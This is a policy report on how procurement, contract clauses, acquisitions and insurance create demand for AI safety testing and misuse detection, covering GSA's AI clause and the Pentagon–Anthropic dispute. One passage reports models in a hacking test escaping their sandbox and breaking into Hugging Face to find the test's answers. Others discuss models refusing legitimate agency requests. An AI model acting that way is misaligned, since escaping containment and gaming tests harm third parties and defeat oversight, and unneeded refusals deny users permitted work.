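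Agencies may still ask for the attestation form or write their own requirements. OMB rescinded the common requirement so that each agency could fit its demands to its own risks, as Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) explains. This could produce better requirements, but Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026) predicts more uncertainty for software companies. A security firm would also find it harder to build one service that satisfies every agency.

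### Screening orders for DNA

Companies that make synthetic DNA can check whether a customer is ordering part of a dangerous pathogen. This form of misuse detection has the same externality as misuse detection for AI, because the public gains far more from it than the laboratories that buy the DNA do.

The US government first published voluntary guidance on screening synthetic DNA orders in 2010. In April 2024, the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), from the White House science office (OSTP), announced that agencies would require researchers, as a condition of funding, to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow its screening practices. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had called for the framework.

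1. An agency gives a laboratory a grant on condition that it uses a compliant supplier.
2. The supplier attests that it complies. As *White House publishes framework for Nucleic Acid Screening* describes, it has to screen customers and the sequences they order, report suspicious orders to the FBI, keep records and meet some basic requirements for information security.
3. The supplier builds or buys a screening tool and keeps its database of dangerous sequences up to date.
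4. A laboratory with its own benchtop synthesiser has to buy it from a compliant manufacturer. The Center for Health Security's *FAQs* explain that manufacturers should build screening into the machine, so that it checks a sequence before making it.

The government used its position as a funder to create demand for screening tools without having to buy the tools or the DNA itself. OSTP also expected other research funders to adopt the requirement, which would have increased s in the condition above.

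Suppose, with invented numbers, that a supplier makes $20 on each order from a federally funded laboratory and that screening costs $4 an order. If complying means screening every order, the supplier should comply when at least 20% of its orders come from such laboratories. A supplier that gets 5% of its orders from them should give up those customers and save $4 an order.

This matters more for DNA than for cars, because a padded dashboard protects the driver whatever other people buy, while screening protects the public only if a customer turned away by one supplier cannot order from another. The suppliers with the least reason to comply would also be the most useful to an attacker. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation points out in *Report Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) that many commercial orders fall outside federal funding rules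 but carry similar risks. It wants Congress to give regulators clear authority over all of them.

The rule had little time to have an effect. In May 2025, just over a year after OSTP published the framework, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days. Legis1 (2026) reports that they had still not done so by July 2026, and *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) describes the future of screening as uncertain. The original framework was due to widen its definition of a dangerous sequence in October 2026. That could have given toolmakers a reason to invest in better detection, but no one could rely on the date after the order.

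Even a longer trial might have shown only a modest effect, because responsible suppliers were already screening voluntarily. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* argues that a universal rule would help those companies, since rivals could no longer undercut them by skipping the checks. In June 2026, researchers, technologists and former White House officials called for mandatory screening in an open letter, covered in GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

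### What separated success from paperwork

The procurement rules that changed products gave suppliers specific requirements to meet. GSA's steering-column standard became a general one, which Bunch and Kubacki describe. When a dummy body hits the wheel at 15 miles an hour, the force on its chest must not exceed 2,500 pounds. A laboratory can check that without trusting the manufacturer. The software attestation, by contrast, mostly required companies to describe how they worked. A misuse detection rule comparable to the steering-column standard would specify the set of attacks, the share of them the detector must catch and the share of innocent requests it may flag.

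A clear test can still measure the wrong thing. LEED rewards design features more than energy use, and Simcoe and Toffel did not measure whether the additional buildings helped the environment. They also warn that a single pass mark can tempt suppliers who would have exceeded it to stop just above it. One remedy is to use grades, which the National Transportation Safety Board's *Roles of General Services Administration and Department of Transportation* (1970) recommended for government cars. It also urged GSA to start setting standards above the legal minimum again. Higher standards would have kept the government useful as an early customer after the general law caught up with GSA's first list of requirements.

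A buyer's size seems to matter less than whether suppliers expect its requirements to last. Federal car orders were tiny, but manufacturers had good reason to think that the requirements would spread. By 2008, 155 American cities had some kind of green building ordinance, so no single election could end the demand for LEED. Cyber Essentials has survived several changes of prime minister. The software and DNA rules both depended on presidential policy, and the next administration abandoned one and suspended progress on the other. It also dropped its predecessor's plan to write software attestation into the main federal purchasing regulation, as Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026) notes.

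A steady buyer also has to pay enough. When GSA sought bids for the 3,177 sedans in 1968, only American Motors bid, though three or four companies usually did. Congress had kept the price limit at $1,500 for ten years, even though the government now required more safety equipment and other costs had risen. The larger manufacturers could easily do without the government's business.

Private customers benefit most directly when the supplier sells everyone the same product. A separate production line for a few thousand safer cars would have been expensive. Separate versions of software can be cheap, and an AI vendor could switch on extra monitoring for government accounts only. Private customers can also benefit when the products differ but the suppliers' skills are shared. Every building in California was different, but public and private developers hired from the same pool of architects. In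 AI, the equivalent would be red teams that learn their trade on government contracts and then work for banks.

Legal requirements eventually took over from purchasing rules in the cases where a standard reached nearly everyone, including green building, for which California introduced a statewide policy in 2009. In the 1960s the purchasing rule made legislation easier, because regulators could start from standards that engineers already knew how to meet.

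How much a market needs that legal backing depends on who benefits. A bank that pays a red team to protect its own data is like a developer who earns more rent from a green building, and it may keep paying after a government contract has helped the red team get started. A company that pays for misuse detection to protect strangers is closer to a DNA supplier, and procurement alone cannot stop a rival from serving the people the first company turns away.

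## What governments ask for when they buy AI

GSA's car standards of the 1960s specified exactly what manufacturers had to fit. In 2026 the same agency wrote a standard contract clause for AI, but most of it protects the government's data, and only a few lines could lead anyone to buy safety testing. That same year, the Pentagon banned a supplier for keeping two restrictions on how the military could use its model. American public buyers clearly want secure, reliable AI, but they are much less willing to accept limits that a vendor sets.

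### GSA's clause through three versions

GSA negotiates standing contracts that other federal agencies order from, so a clause in those contracts can apply to many vendors. GSA published the first draft of clause 552.239-7001 on 6 March 2026, a week after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's models.

The draft clause, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), gave the government a licence to use a contractor's AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". It also barred the system from refusing a request because of the contractor's or developer's "discretionary policies". The clause overrode any conflicting terms of service from the vendor.

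The ban on refusals did not require anyone to change a model's weights, so refusals learned in training could presumably have stayed. Vendors would have had to remove a separate classifier that blocked requests under their own policies, but they could have kept a detector that only recorded suspicious requests. The draft would therefore have reduced demand for safeguards that block misuse, at least in products for agencies.

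An agency can have good reasons to want fewer refusals. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. A question about a dangerous pathogen may be routine for the CDC even if it might look suspicious coming from a stranger. Anthropic and its partners solved the problem by adjusting the CDC's access rather than removing the safeguard for everyone.

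GSA dropped the ban on refusals and replaced the licence in its second draft, in June. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, explain that the new licence covered only the purposes defined in the contract and commercially available features. The draft also softened a ban on foreign AI components. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists new protections for contractors, such as written notice and a chance to fix a problem before the government terminates a contract for cause.

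The June draft made one requirement stricter by telling contractors to ensure that their models followed "unbiased AI principles", which covered truthfulness and political neutrality. The March draft had required only "commercial efforts" to do so. Pullin and colleagues warned that the change could cause problems for contractors whose AI suppliers had built-in safety policies, and advised these contractors to record cases in which a model declined to answer a question relevant to the government.

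GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer and issued the final text at the end of September, effective 19 October. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the clause now applies only when the government is buying AI, so a consultancy that uses a chatbot internally is normally exempt. GSA removed the list of unbiased AI principles, and contractors must use "reasonable efforts" to make their models accurate and objective. If the government terminates an order for cause, the contractor's liability for the cost of removing the system is limited to 25% of the order's value, which is $250,000 on a $1 million order.

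The final text is a "class deviation", so GSA can apply it before completing formal rulemaking, and it lasts until GSA rescinds it or makes it a regulation. GSA planned to add the clause to its standing contracts in an update on 6 November, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Testing firms deciding whether to hire people because of the clause have reason to be cautious, since the software attestation rule lasted less than four years.

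### Which duties would make a vendor buy safety work

**Data.** Both drafts gave the government ownership of whatever officials typed into a model and whatever came out. Vendors could not use this data to train models or plan their marketing. They had to keep it apart from other customers' data, restrict and log human access, and delete it when the contract ended. The March draft also included a request for any vendor tools that help agencies keep personal information out of prompts. None of these terms requires red teaming, but the vendors' duties should bring work to firms that sell encryption, access controls and secure deletion.

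The data duties could even make misuse detection harder. Suppose an official uses a chatbot to search a former partner's tax records. A detector might flag the conversation, but someone then has to read it, and the March draft allowed human review only where "strictly necessary" to provide the system or respond to an incident. The final text is less strict and, according to Will, lets security and similar service providers see government data to the extent the contract requires. Monitoring that the agency runs in its own storage would probably still be easier to sell.

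**Notice of weaker safeguards.** A contractor must tell the government within seven days about a material change that weakens safety guardrails, increases bias or makes the model less truthful. This duty comes closest to creating repeat business for testers, because a contractor has to test the system before and after an update to know whether it has weakened a safeguard.

Such a test can be cheap. Suppose a safeguard blocks 95% of harmful test requests, and an update cuts this to 90%, which doubles the share that gets through. If the vendor sends 50 requests to each version, it should expect 47 or 48 blocks before the update and 45 after, a difference that could easily be due to chance. By the usual statistical standard, it would need about 430 requests for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Software can send that many in minutes, although someone has to write good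 requests and check the answers.

In both drafts, the seven days began when the contractor identified the change. This is a weakness, because a vendor that never tested would have had less to report than a careful one. GSA could remove the incentive not to test by requiring vendors to test after every change of model and report the result, whether good or bad.

Another provision in the March draft would help testers. Before replacing a model, a contractor had to make a reasonable effort to give the government access to both the old and new models, for 30 days if the new one was a major version and 15 if it was minor. The two testers in the wholesaler's example needed about ten working days to attack the agent and write their report, so 30 days would leave time for repairs and a retest, but 15 would leave almost none.

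**The government's right to test.** The government may run automated assessments of a model for safety, bias, truthfulness, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses. Under the March draft, the contractor had to provide the tools and interfaces for this, and the government could keep its tests secret. Secret tests are more informative because a vendor cannot tune its model to questions it has not seen.

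A right to test creates demand only if vendors expect the government to use it. A vendor should pay for its own test beforehand if

q × (f₀ − f₁) × L > C

Here q is the chance that the government tests the model, f₀ is the chance that the model fails without preparation, f₁ is the chance that it fails after a private test and repairs, L is what the vendor loses if it fails, and C is the cost of the private test and repairs. Suppose a contract brings $2 million in profit, all of which the vendor would lose if the model failed, and preparation costs $30,000 and cuts the chance of failure from 20% to 5%. If the government tests one model in 20, preparation is worth 0.05 × 0.15 × $2 million = $15,000, which is less than it costs. If the government tests every model, preparation is worth $300,000. The vendor should prepare once q passes 10%.

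Agencies could also buy the tests, which would give testing firms direct income. But the right covers automated assessments, so it favours firms that build benchmarks over teams of people who look for new kinds of attack. A firm that supplies a benchmark also has reason to read its contract closely, because the March draft classed every benchmark that the government "developed or used" as government data, which the government owns.

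Vendors don't know what counts as passing, which makes it harder to prepare. The March draft set no pass mark, and the final text lets the government decide which factors to assess, so a red team cannot tell a client whether it will pass. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing models for bias but told Will (2026), in *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, that she does not know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" means.

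The June draft let the government suspend a model until the vendor had dealt with performance problems. The final text lets it suspend a model "at any time". This lets agencies respond quickly if a model turns out to be dangerous, and it raises L. But it also weakens the link between safety and sales, because a vendor whose model passes every test can still lose the business for an unrelated reason.

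The March draft let the government request only "existing commercial documentation" on testing, known limitations and risk management. A developer that already published a system card could send that. The clause therefore gave vendors little reason to commission a threat model, and the draft contained no questions about who might misuse the system or how.

**Flowdown.** Under the final text, contractors pass the clause on to subcontractors that handle government data. This addresses some of contractors' objections about open-weight models, since a developer whose model runs on someone else's computers may never handle the data. Nvidia argued in its comments that duties should depend on who handles the data rather than on "the model's authorship". Authorship matters more for safety testing, because the developer usually knows most about how a model's safeguards have changed.

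The final text also lets contractors use subcontractors' attestations and records of their own checks to show compliance so, as with the software attestations, they don't have to hire a tester.

### The White House memoranda behind the clause

GSA's clause implements part of a wider federal policy. In April 2025, the White House budget office issued two memoranda, one on how agencies use AI (M-25-21) and one on how they buy it (M-25-22). In the March draft of the clause, GSA took its definition of American AI systems from M-25-22 and asked contractors for information that agencies need for the impact assessments M-25-21 requires.

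M-25-21 has more to do with safety than the clause does. It applies stricter rules to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system and assess its likely effects before using it, then keep monitoring it. If the tax office in the earlier examples were a federal agency, these rules would cover a model that chose which taxpayers to investigate, but probably not a chatbot that explained opening hours.

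These duties fall on the agency. It can use its own staff, ask the vendor for evidence or hire an outside firm, and only the last option necessarily creates paid work for independent testers. The assessment mainly covers harm from the agency's own use of AI, so it excludes fraud committed by someone else using the same model.

A separate executive order from July 2025 requires agencies to buy only language models that follow the unbiased AI principles. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, told Will that GSA had limited options while that order remained in force. She thinks GSA's retreat from the principles reflects how unworkable they are, both technically and in contracts. The final clause still lets the government ask for documents and testing methods related to the principles. A vendor may therefore spend its testing budget on political neutrality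 before spending any of it on misuse.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes in detail what the government was using and how the relationship broke down.

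Claude Gov, the national security version of Claude, had fewer safeguards than the commercial one. Its monitor scored prompts for risk but could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores. Anthropic also relied on a usage policy, which allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. This policy was only a contract term. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not see directly how the Pentagon used the model.

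In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its usage restrictions with permission "for all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put a similar term into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. It also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a lawful use could still be harmful. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

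The Pentagon mainly argued that a supplier should not have a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said its leaders had suggested in December that officials could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to a restriction. If Anthropic did propose this, a commander would understandably object. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation, although Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

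The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that filed a brief supporting the government, makes the Pentagon's case in more general terms. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that a vendor's power to withhold access or set conditions on it creates an operational risk even if the vendor doesn't intend sabotage. This is the strongest version of the argument because it doesn't depend on Anthropic's motives and would apply equally to a vendor that wanted to raise its prices in wartime.

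Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. If it refused, he said, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services without the restrictions. When the deadline came, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the label and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. He formally designated it a supply-chain risk on 3 March.

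#### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and gone beyond what the law on supply-chain risk allows. That law concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system.

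Lin found little evidence of any such risk. The government's entire explanation was a four-page memo by Michael, which warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude mid-operation. But Anthropic showed that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and the government did not contradict this. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying "we are very close here".

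The federal appeals court in Washington, which considered the designation under the other law, declined in April to suspend it while the case continued. The court compared a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judges managing military procurement during a war, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it ruled for the government by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority thought the designation was reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

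Katsas's worry applies even if Anthropic has no access to the model, because training can cause a model to refuse an order. Lin noted that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before using it, and that the government had not explained why this was inadequate. Testing would catch frequent refusals but could miss rare ones. If a model refuses one legitimate request in 10,000, a test with 1,000 requests has about a 90% chance of missing the problem. Tests of every other vendor's models have the same limitation, so this is a better argument for much more testing than for excluding one company.

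On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision when he wrote on 20 November.

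Civilian agencies have meanwhile returned to Anthropic. On 27 October, GSA announced an expanded agreement that gives federal agencies 40% off Claude's usage prices with no minimum purchase (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*).

#### What the dispute means for sellers of safety

The Pentagon objected to a supplier deciding what the military could do with its product, not to safety work in general. It vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a security clearance, and it tests every new model. It could still buy a service that measures how often a model fails, but it probably would not buy a product that blocks users unless it controlled the settings.

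Testing might have narrowed the disagreement over whether Claude is reliable enough for autonomous weapons. That is partly a question of fact, and an independent team could measure how often Claude picks the wrong target in simulations. Testing could not settle the other disagreement, over whether a government should use AI for mass surveillance that the law allows.

For developers, the penalty matters more than the lost contract. The agreement was worth at most $200 million, but Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business. A developer can afford to lose one customer over a restriction, but if refusing that customer's terms also drives away contractors and other agencies, the restriction becomes far more expensive and developers may offer fewer. Lin's ruling blocked the widest measures, including the ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic. But she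 also accepted that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI vendor, so even if Anthropic won completely, the Pentagon would not have to buy AI with Anthropic's restrictions.

### California, the European Union and Britain

California's executive order N-5-26 called for recommendations within 120 days on having companies that sell AI to the state attest to their safeguards against misuse and explain them. This is closer to misuse detection than anything in GSA's clause. An attestation by itself would probably change little, for the same reasons as the federal one for software. The explanation could be more useful, because to explain why a safeguard is adequate, a vendor has to say who might misuse the product and what would stop them, which is most of a threat model. But a vendor could also write reassuring generalities, so the explanation's usefulness depends largely on whether state officials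 reject bad ones.

The European Union has model clauses that public buyers can attach to contracts for AI. A group of procurement specialists supported by the European Commission published an updated set in March 2025, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for the rest. The full version follows the EU's AI Act and requires the supplier to test the system, keep technical documents, cooperate with audits and identify risks, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse. These duties cover threat modelling and testing more directly than GSA's do. However, the clauses are voluntary, and a supplier can do much of the work itself.

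Britain's gentler plan is AI Management Essentials, a self-assessment tool that DSIT began consulting on in November 2024 and intended to build into government procurement. The draft tool asked companies about their policies, risk assessments, data management and procedures for reporting problems. It drew on standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 and, like that standard, covered a company's management rather than its products. A small firm that had never written down its risks might learn from the exercise and hire a consultant to help.

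The table compares these requirements by the evidence needed to meet them and the safety work they would give a vendor or agency reason to buy.

| Requirement | Evidence demanded | Safety product it would create demand for |
|---|---|---|
| GSA: protect government data | Access logs, records of checks, subcontractors' attestations | Data security and privacy tools; little misuse detection |
| GSA: seven-day notice of weaker safeguards | Written notice of the change | Safeguard tests before and after each update, if vendors choose to look |
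| GSA: government's right to test | Access for automated assessments | Benchmarks for agencies; private tests for vendors that expect an assessment |
| GSA: suspension at any time | None | None directly, though it raises the cost of failing a test |
| M-25-21: rules for high-impact AI | The agency's own tests, impact assessment and monitoring | Application testing and monitoring, where agencies lack the staff |
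| Pentagon: any lawful use | Agreement to the contract term | None; the Pentagon's separate evaluations create demand for reliability and security testing |
| California: N-5-26 | Attestation and explanation of safeguards | Threat modelling, if officials reject vague explanations |
| EU model clauses, full version | Risk analysis, test results, technical documents, cooperation with audits | Threat modelling, testing and audits, where buyers adopt the clauses |
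| UK self-assessment tool | Answers to a questionnaire | Advice on managing AI; little technical testing |

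## What private buyers and insurers pay for

Companies buy a good deal of AI security that no government contract requires. Some of the best public evidence of this demand is the prices security vendors pay for AI security start-ups, because a vendor should spend $300 million on a start-up only if it expects customers. Forrester's *Securing AI’s M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On* counts eight such acquisitions in 18 months, together worth more than $2 billion. The table shows seven of them, plus three from 2026 reported in Fintool's *Palo Alto Networks' $400M Koi Deal Targets AI's Blind Spot* (2026) and SecurityWeek (2026).

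| Buyer | Firm bought | Date | Reported price | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | 2025 | $650 million | A new line of AI security products |
| Cato Networks | Aim Security | 2025 | $300–350 million | AI governance within its network security service |
| Check Point | Lakera | 2025 | About $300 million | Filters for running models and agents |
| CrowdStrike | Pangea | 2025 | $260 million | Detecting and responding to attacks on AI |
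| SentinelOne | Prompt Security | 2025 | About $250 million | Monitoring the use of generative AI |
| F5 | CalypsoAI | 2025 | $180 million | Defences around models in use |
| Tenable | Apex Security | 2025 | About $105 million | Managing the risk of attacks on AI systems |
| Palo Alto Networks | Koi | February 2026 | About $400 million | Security for AI agents inside companies |
| Akamai | LayerX | May 2026 | About $205 million | Control of AI use in browsers and applications |
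| Check Point | Deepchecks | May 2026 | $10–20 million | Staff and technology for evaluating AI |

The eighth deal Forrester lists is Cisco's purchase of Robust Intelligence for an estimated $500 million. AI developers are also buying companies, and *Cybersecurity M&A Targets AI Agents and Browser Security* (Curry, 2026) lists OpenAI among the recent acquirers.

The acquisition prices probably overstate customer spending at the time. Forrester thinks the vendors wanted skilled staff and early customers, but mainly didn't want to be the only large vendor with nothing to say about AI security. Rules also create some of the demand. In February 2026 the security vendor Sophos bought Arco Cyber, a British assurance firm that helps customers keep up with compliance requirements (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026).

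Check Point paid at least 15 times as much for Lakera, which makes filters, as for Deepchecks, which evaluates AI systems. The comparison is rough because Check Point bought only Deepchecks' team and intellectual property, but the price difference is consistent with the steadier income that filters can bring.

The acquisitions may hurt the remaining independent firms. Forrester expects vendors to build prompt filtering and model scanning into firewalls and other products that customers already own, and a bank that gets a filter with its firewall has little reason to buy another. Neil MacDonald, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, says in CRN's *10 Big Cybersecurity Acquisition Deals In 2025* (2025) that smaller companies find it difficult to compete with large ones. Ownership also affects independence, because a red team that belongs to Check Point cannot impartially assess a chatbot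 that relies on Check Point's filter.

### Whose safety the money buys

Almost all of these products protect the customer's own data and systems. Forrester says vendors wanted to fill gaps in protection against prompt injection, tampering with models and data leaks through AI. None of the purposes it lists is to stop a user who wants help with a biological weapon. A company could set a filter to block such requests if it cared about them.

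*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI because they feared errors and malfunctions. In another survey it cites, 87% of respondents called AI-related vulnerabilities the fastest-growing cyber risk. These are mostly worries about the respondents' own businesses.

The restricted models that Anthropic sells to vetted organisations do more to benefit people other than the buyer. In April 2026 the company limited access to its Mythos model to vetted organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, because it judged the model's hacking ability too dangerous for general release. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), Mythos has found thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely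 used operating systems and browsers. Repairing one of these flaws benefits everyone who uses the software.

Customers must still apply to use the current version, Claude Mythos 5.2, but they pay the same price per token as users of the more restricted Fable 5.2. They are paying for a powerful tool, while Anthropic bears the cost of keeping it from criminals. Sales of Mythos are therefore good evidence that companies will pay to defend themselves, but weak evidence that they will pay to prevent misuse.

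Sometimes the people at risk cannot buy protection. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of models in a sealed environment with their safeguards off. The models found a flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the test's answers. They did not touch customer data. CSIS reports that Hugging Face, which had no contract with OpenAI, asked for a full log of the models' actions and $100 million in computing power for community defences, and that OpenAI had not agreed. Hugging Face could have tested its own systems more thoroughly, but it could not commission a test of OpenAI's.

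### Why willing buyers hold back

Even organisations that want assurance may not buy it. Between August and October 2025, the Alan Turing Institute conducted 15 interviews with people in British defence, security and policing, and with their suppliers. The sample is small, but the interviews revealed obstacles that would not show up in sales figures.

One barrier is that people do not see the need for assurance. Some assume that any system their organisation has bought must already have been through it, and others regard it as box-ticking. An interviewee said that colleagues in defence see it as "standing still and thinking about the problem", which they value less than delivery.

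Buyers who do see the need may not know what to order. "Assurance" can mean a narrow technical test, help with compliance or something much broader, and procurement staff may not realise what evidence they could ask a supplier for. Without certificates for suppliers, officials often adapt an in-house process. One interviewee called these processes "free resources", although they take staff away from other work.

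Secrecy further limits which suppliers buyers can use. Outside testers may need security clearance, and police forces that cannot describe a sensitive operation to the whole market keep using the same few vetted companies. Some organisations also lack realistic places to test, or distrust work done "outside of Crown control". Slow procurement is a problem alongside the shortage of money. One interviewee said that buying models the way the military buys tanks would get you "one model a decade".

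A private bank would face few of the problems with clearance, but it could easily have the others. More money alone would not fix them, because a bank that believes its chatbot has already been tested will not order a test.

### How an insurer could create demand

An insurer could remove some of these obstacles by telling the customer which test to buy. Companies that deploy AI have reason to want insurance because developers' contracts leave them with most of the risk. OpenAI's standard terms, for example, limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A company that pays $50,000 a year and loses $2 million could recover at most $50,000 from OpenAI. However, developers cover customers against some intellectual property claims.

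Trout and colleagues, who include people from insurers, brokers and AI developers, describe how insurance could then lead to safety work:

1. **Conditions.** The insurer refuses cover until the customer has had its AI agent red-teamed or certified.
2. **Premiums.** It charges less to customers with better test scores or safeguards.
3. **Monitoring.** It asks for new tests during the policy, since a model can change several times in a year.
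4. **Claims.** After a loss, it investigates which safeguard failed and changes its conditions for everyone.

Premium discounts alone may sell few tests. Suppose a company insures an agent for $1 million, and a $30,000 red-teaming exercise with repairs would cut the yearly chance of a full claim from 2% to 1%. Expected claims fall by only $10,000, so the discount should not cover the cost. On a $10 million policy, the same improvement would be worth $100,000. In general, a discount can pay for the test only if

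(p₀ − p₁) × L > C

where p₀ and p₁ are the chances of a claim before and after the test, L is the amount insured and C is the cost of the test and repairs. For a small policy, the insurer would have to make the test a condition or find a much cheaper one.

Insurers have helped improve safety in other fields. They founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the fire hazards of electrical equipment, and came to use its mark to decide whether to insure a product. Legislators later wrote the mark into law. In medicine, insurers' records of malpractice claims against anaesthetists helped researchers develop safer practices. Trout and colleagues credit this work with helping to reduce deaths sharply and make insurance easier to get.

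Cyber insurance is a closer but less encouraging precedent. A 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, as summarised by CSIS, found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, enforced their shallow security requirements inconsistently, and may have encouraged ransomware by reimbursing ransoms. An insurer that demands a $30,000 test can lose the customer to a rival that asks only for a questionnaire. CSIS responds that cyber insurers lacked reliable ways to verify security and pooled too little data on incidents. Better tests would help, but they would not stop insurers from undercutting one another.

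Misuse detection would probably gain less from insurance than red teaming would. Trout and colleagues concede that insurers will always struggle to price or control criminal misuse. An insurer can test an agent to estimate how often it makes mistakes, but criminal misuse is harder to estimate because criminals choose their targets and change their methods, partly in response to who is likely to pay.

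### The policies now on sale

CSIS describes a small market of specialist policies.

| Insurer | What it covers | Limit or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | An AI system performing below an agreed accuracy or error rate | Agreed target for each system |
| Armilla AI | Poor performance, false output and regulatory violations | Up to $25 million |
| AIUC | AI agents | Up to $50 million; certification against AIUC-1 |
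| Testudo | Lawsuits over a company's use of generative AI | Aimed at medium and large companies |
| AXA XL | Data poisoning, infringement of usage rights and violations of the EU's AI Act | Only for companies developing or deploying their own generative models |

The insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines in June 2026, and Beazley asks customers structured questions about how they govern AI. Munich Re has evaluated an AI mortgage-screening tool itself and now insures the tool's performance, an arrangement that comes closest to an ordinary product guarantee.

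AIUC, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, ties insurance to testing most directly. It launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors including Anthropic cofounder Ben Mann (Goldman, 2025, *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*). It insures only agents that meet AIUC-1, its own standard for safety and reliability, and third parties evaluate those agents every quarter. A hundred certified companies with one agent each would need 400 evaluations a year.

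AIUC-1 is also more specific than the management standard ISO/IEC 42001. For hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), it prescribes safeguards such as visible citations and filters that check answers against source material. The agent must also pass outside tests. Under ISO/IEC 42001, which does not mention hallucinations, organisations define and document their own checks. Trout, who works for AIUC, and colleagues admit that AIUC-1 is more rigid and burdensome and changes more often.

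The Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, surveyed 600 corporate insurance decision-makers in six countries. Over 90% wanted insurance cover for generative AI, and more than two-thirds would pay at least 10% more for it. But 10% of a $50,000 premium is $5,000, which would leave little for testing after paying for the extra cover.

Most companies had not bought an AI insurance policy by November 2026, according to Erin Kenneally in Hinton (2026), *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*. Kenneally's company sells evidence about AI risk to insurers, so she has an interest in this market growing.

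### The exclusions

Specialist insurers are adding AI cover, while many large insurers are preparing to remove it. Ordinary business policies mostly didn't mention AI, so they covered many AI losses by default. Trout and colleagues estimate that this "silent" cover accounted for over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents as of March 2026. A company covered this way is insured without anyone having asked how it tests its agents.

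The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, issued exclusions for generative AI in July 2025 that took effect in January 2026. The broadest removes cover for injury, damage and advertising claims "arising out of" generative AI from general liability policies. Others exclude only advertising claims, or only claims about products and finished work. The insurer W.R. Berkley wrote a broader exclusion for claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose its cover if a plaintiff merely alleges that it used AI.

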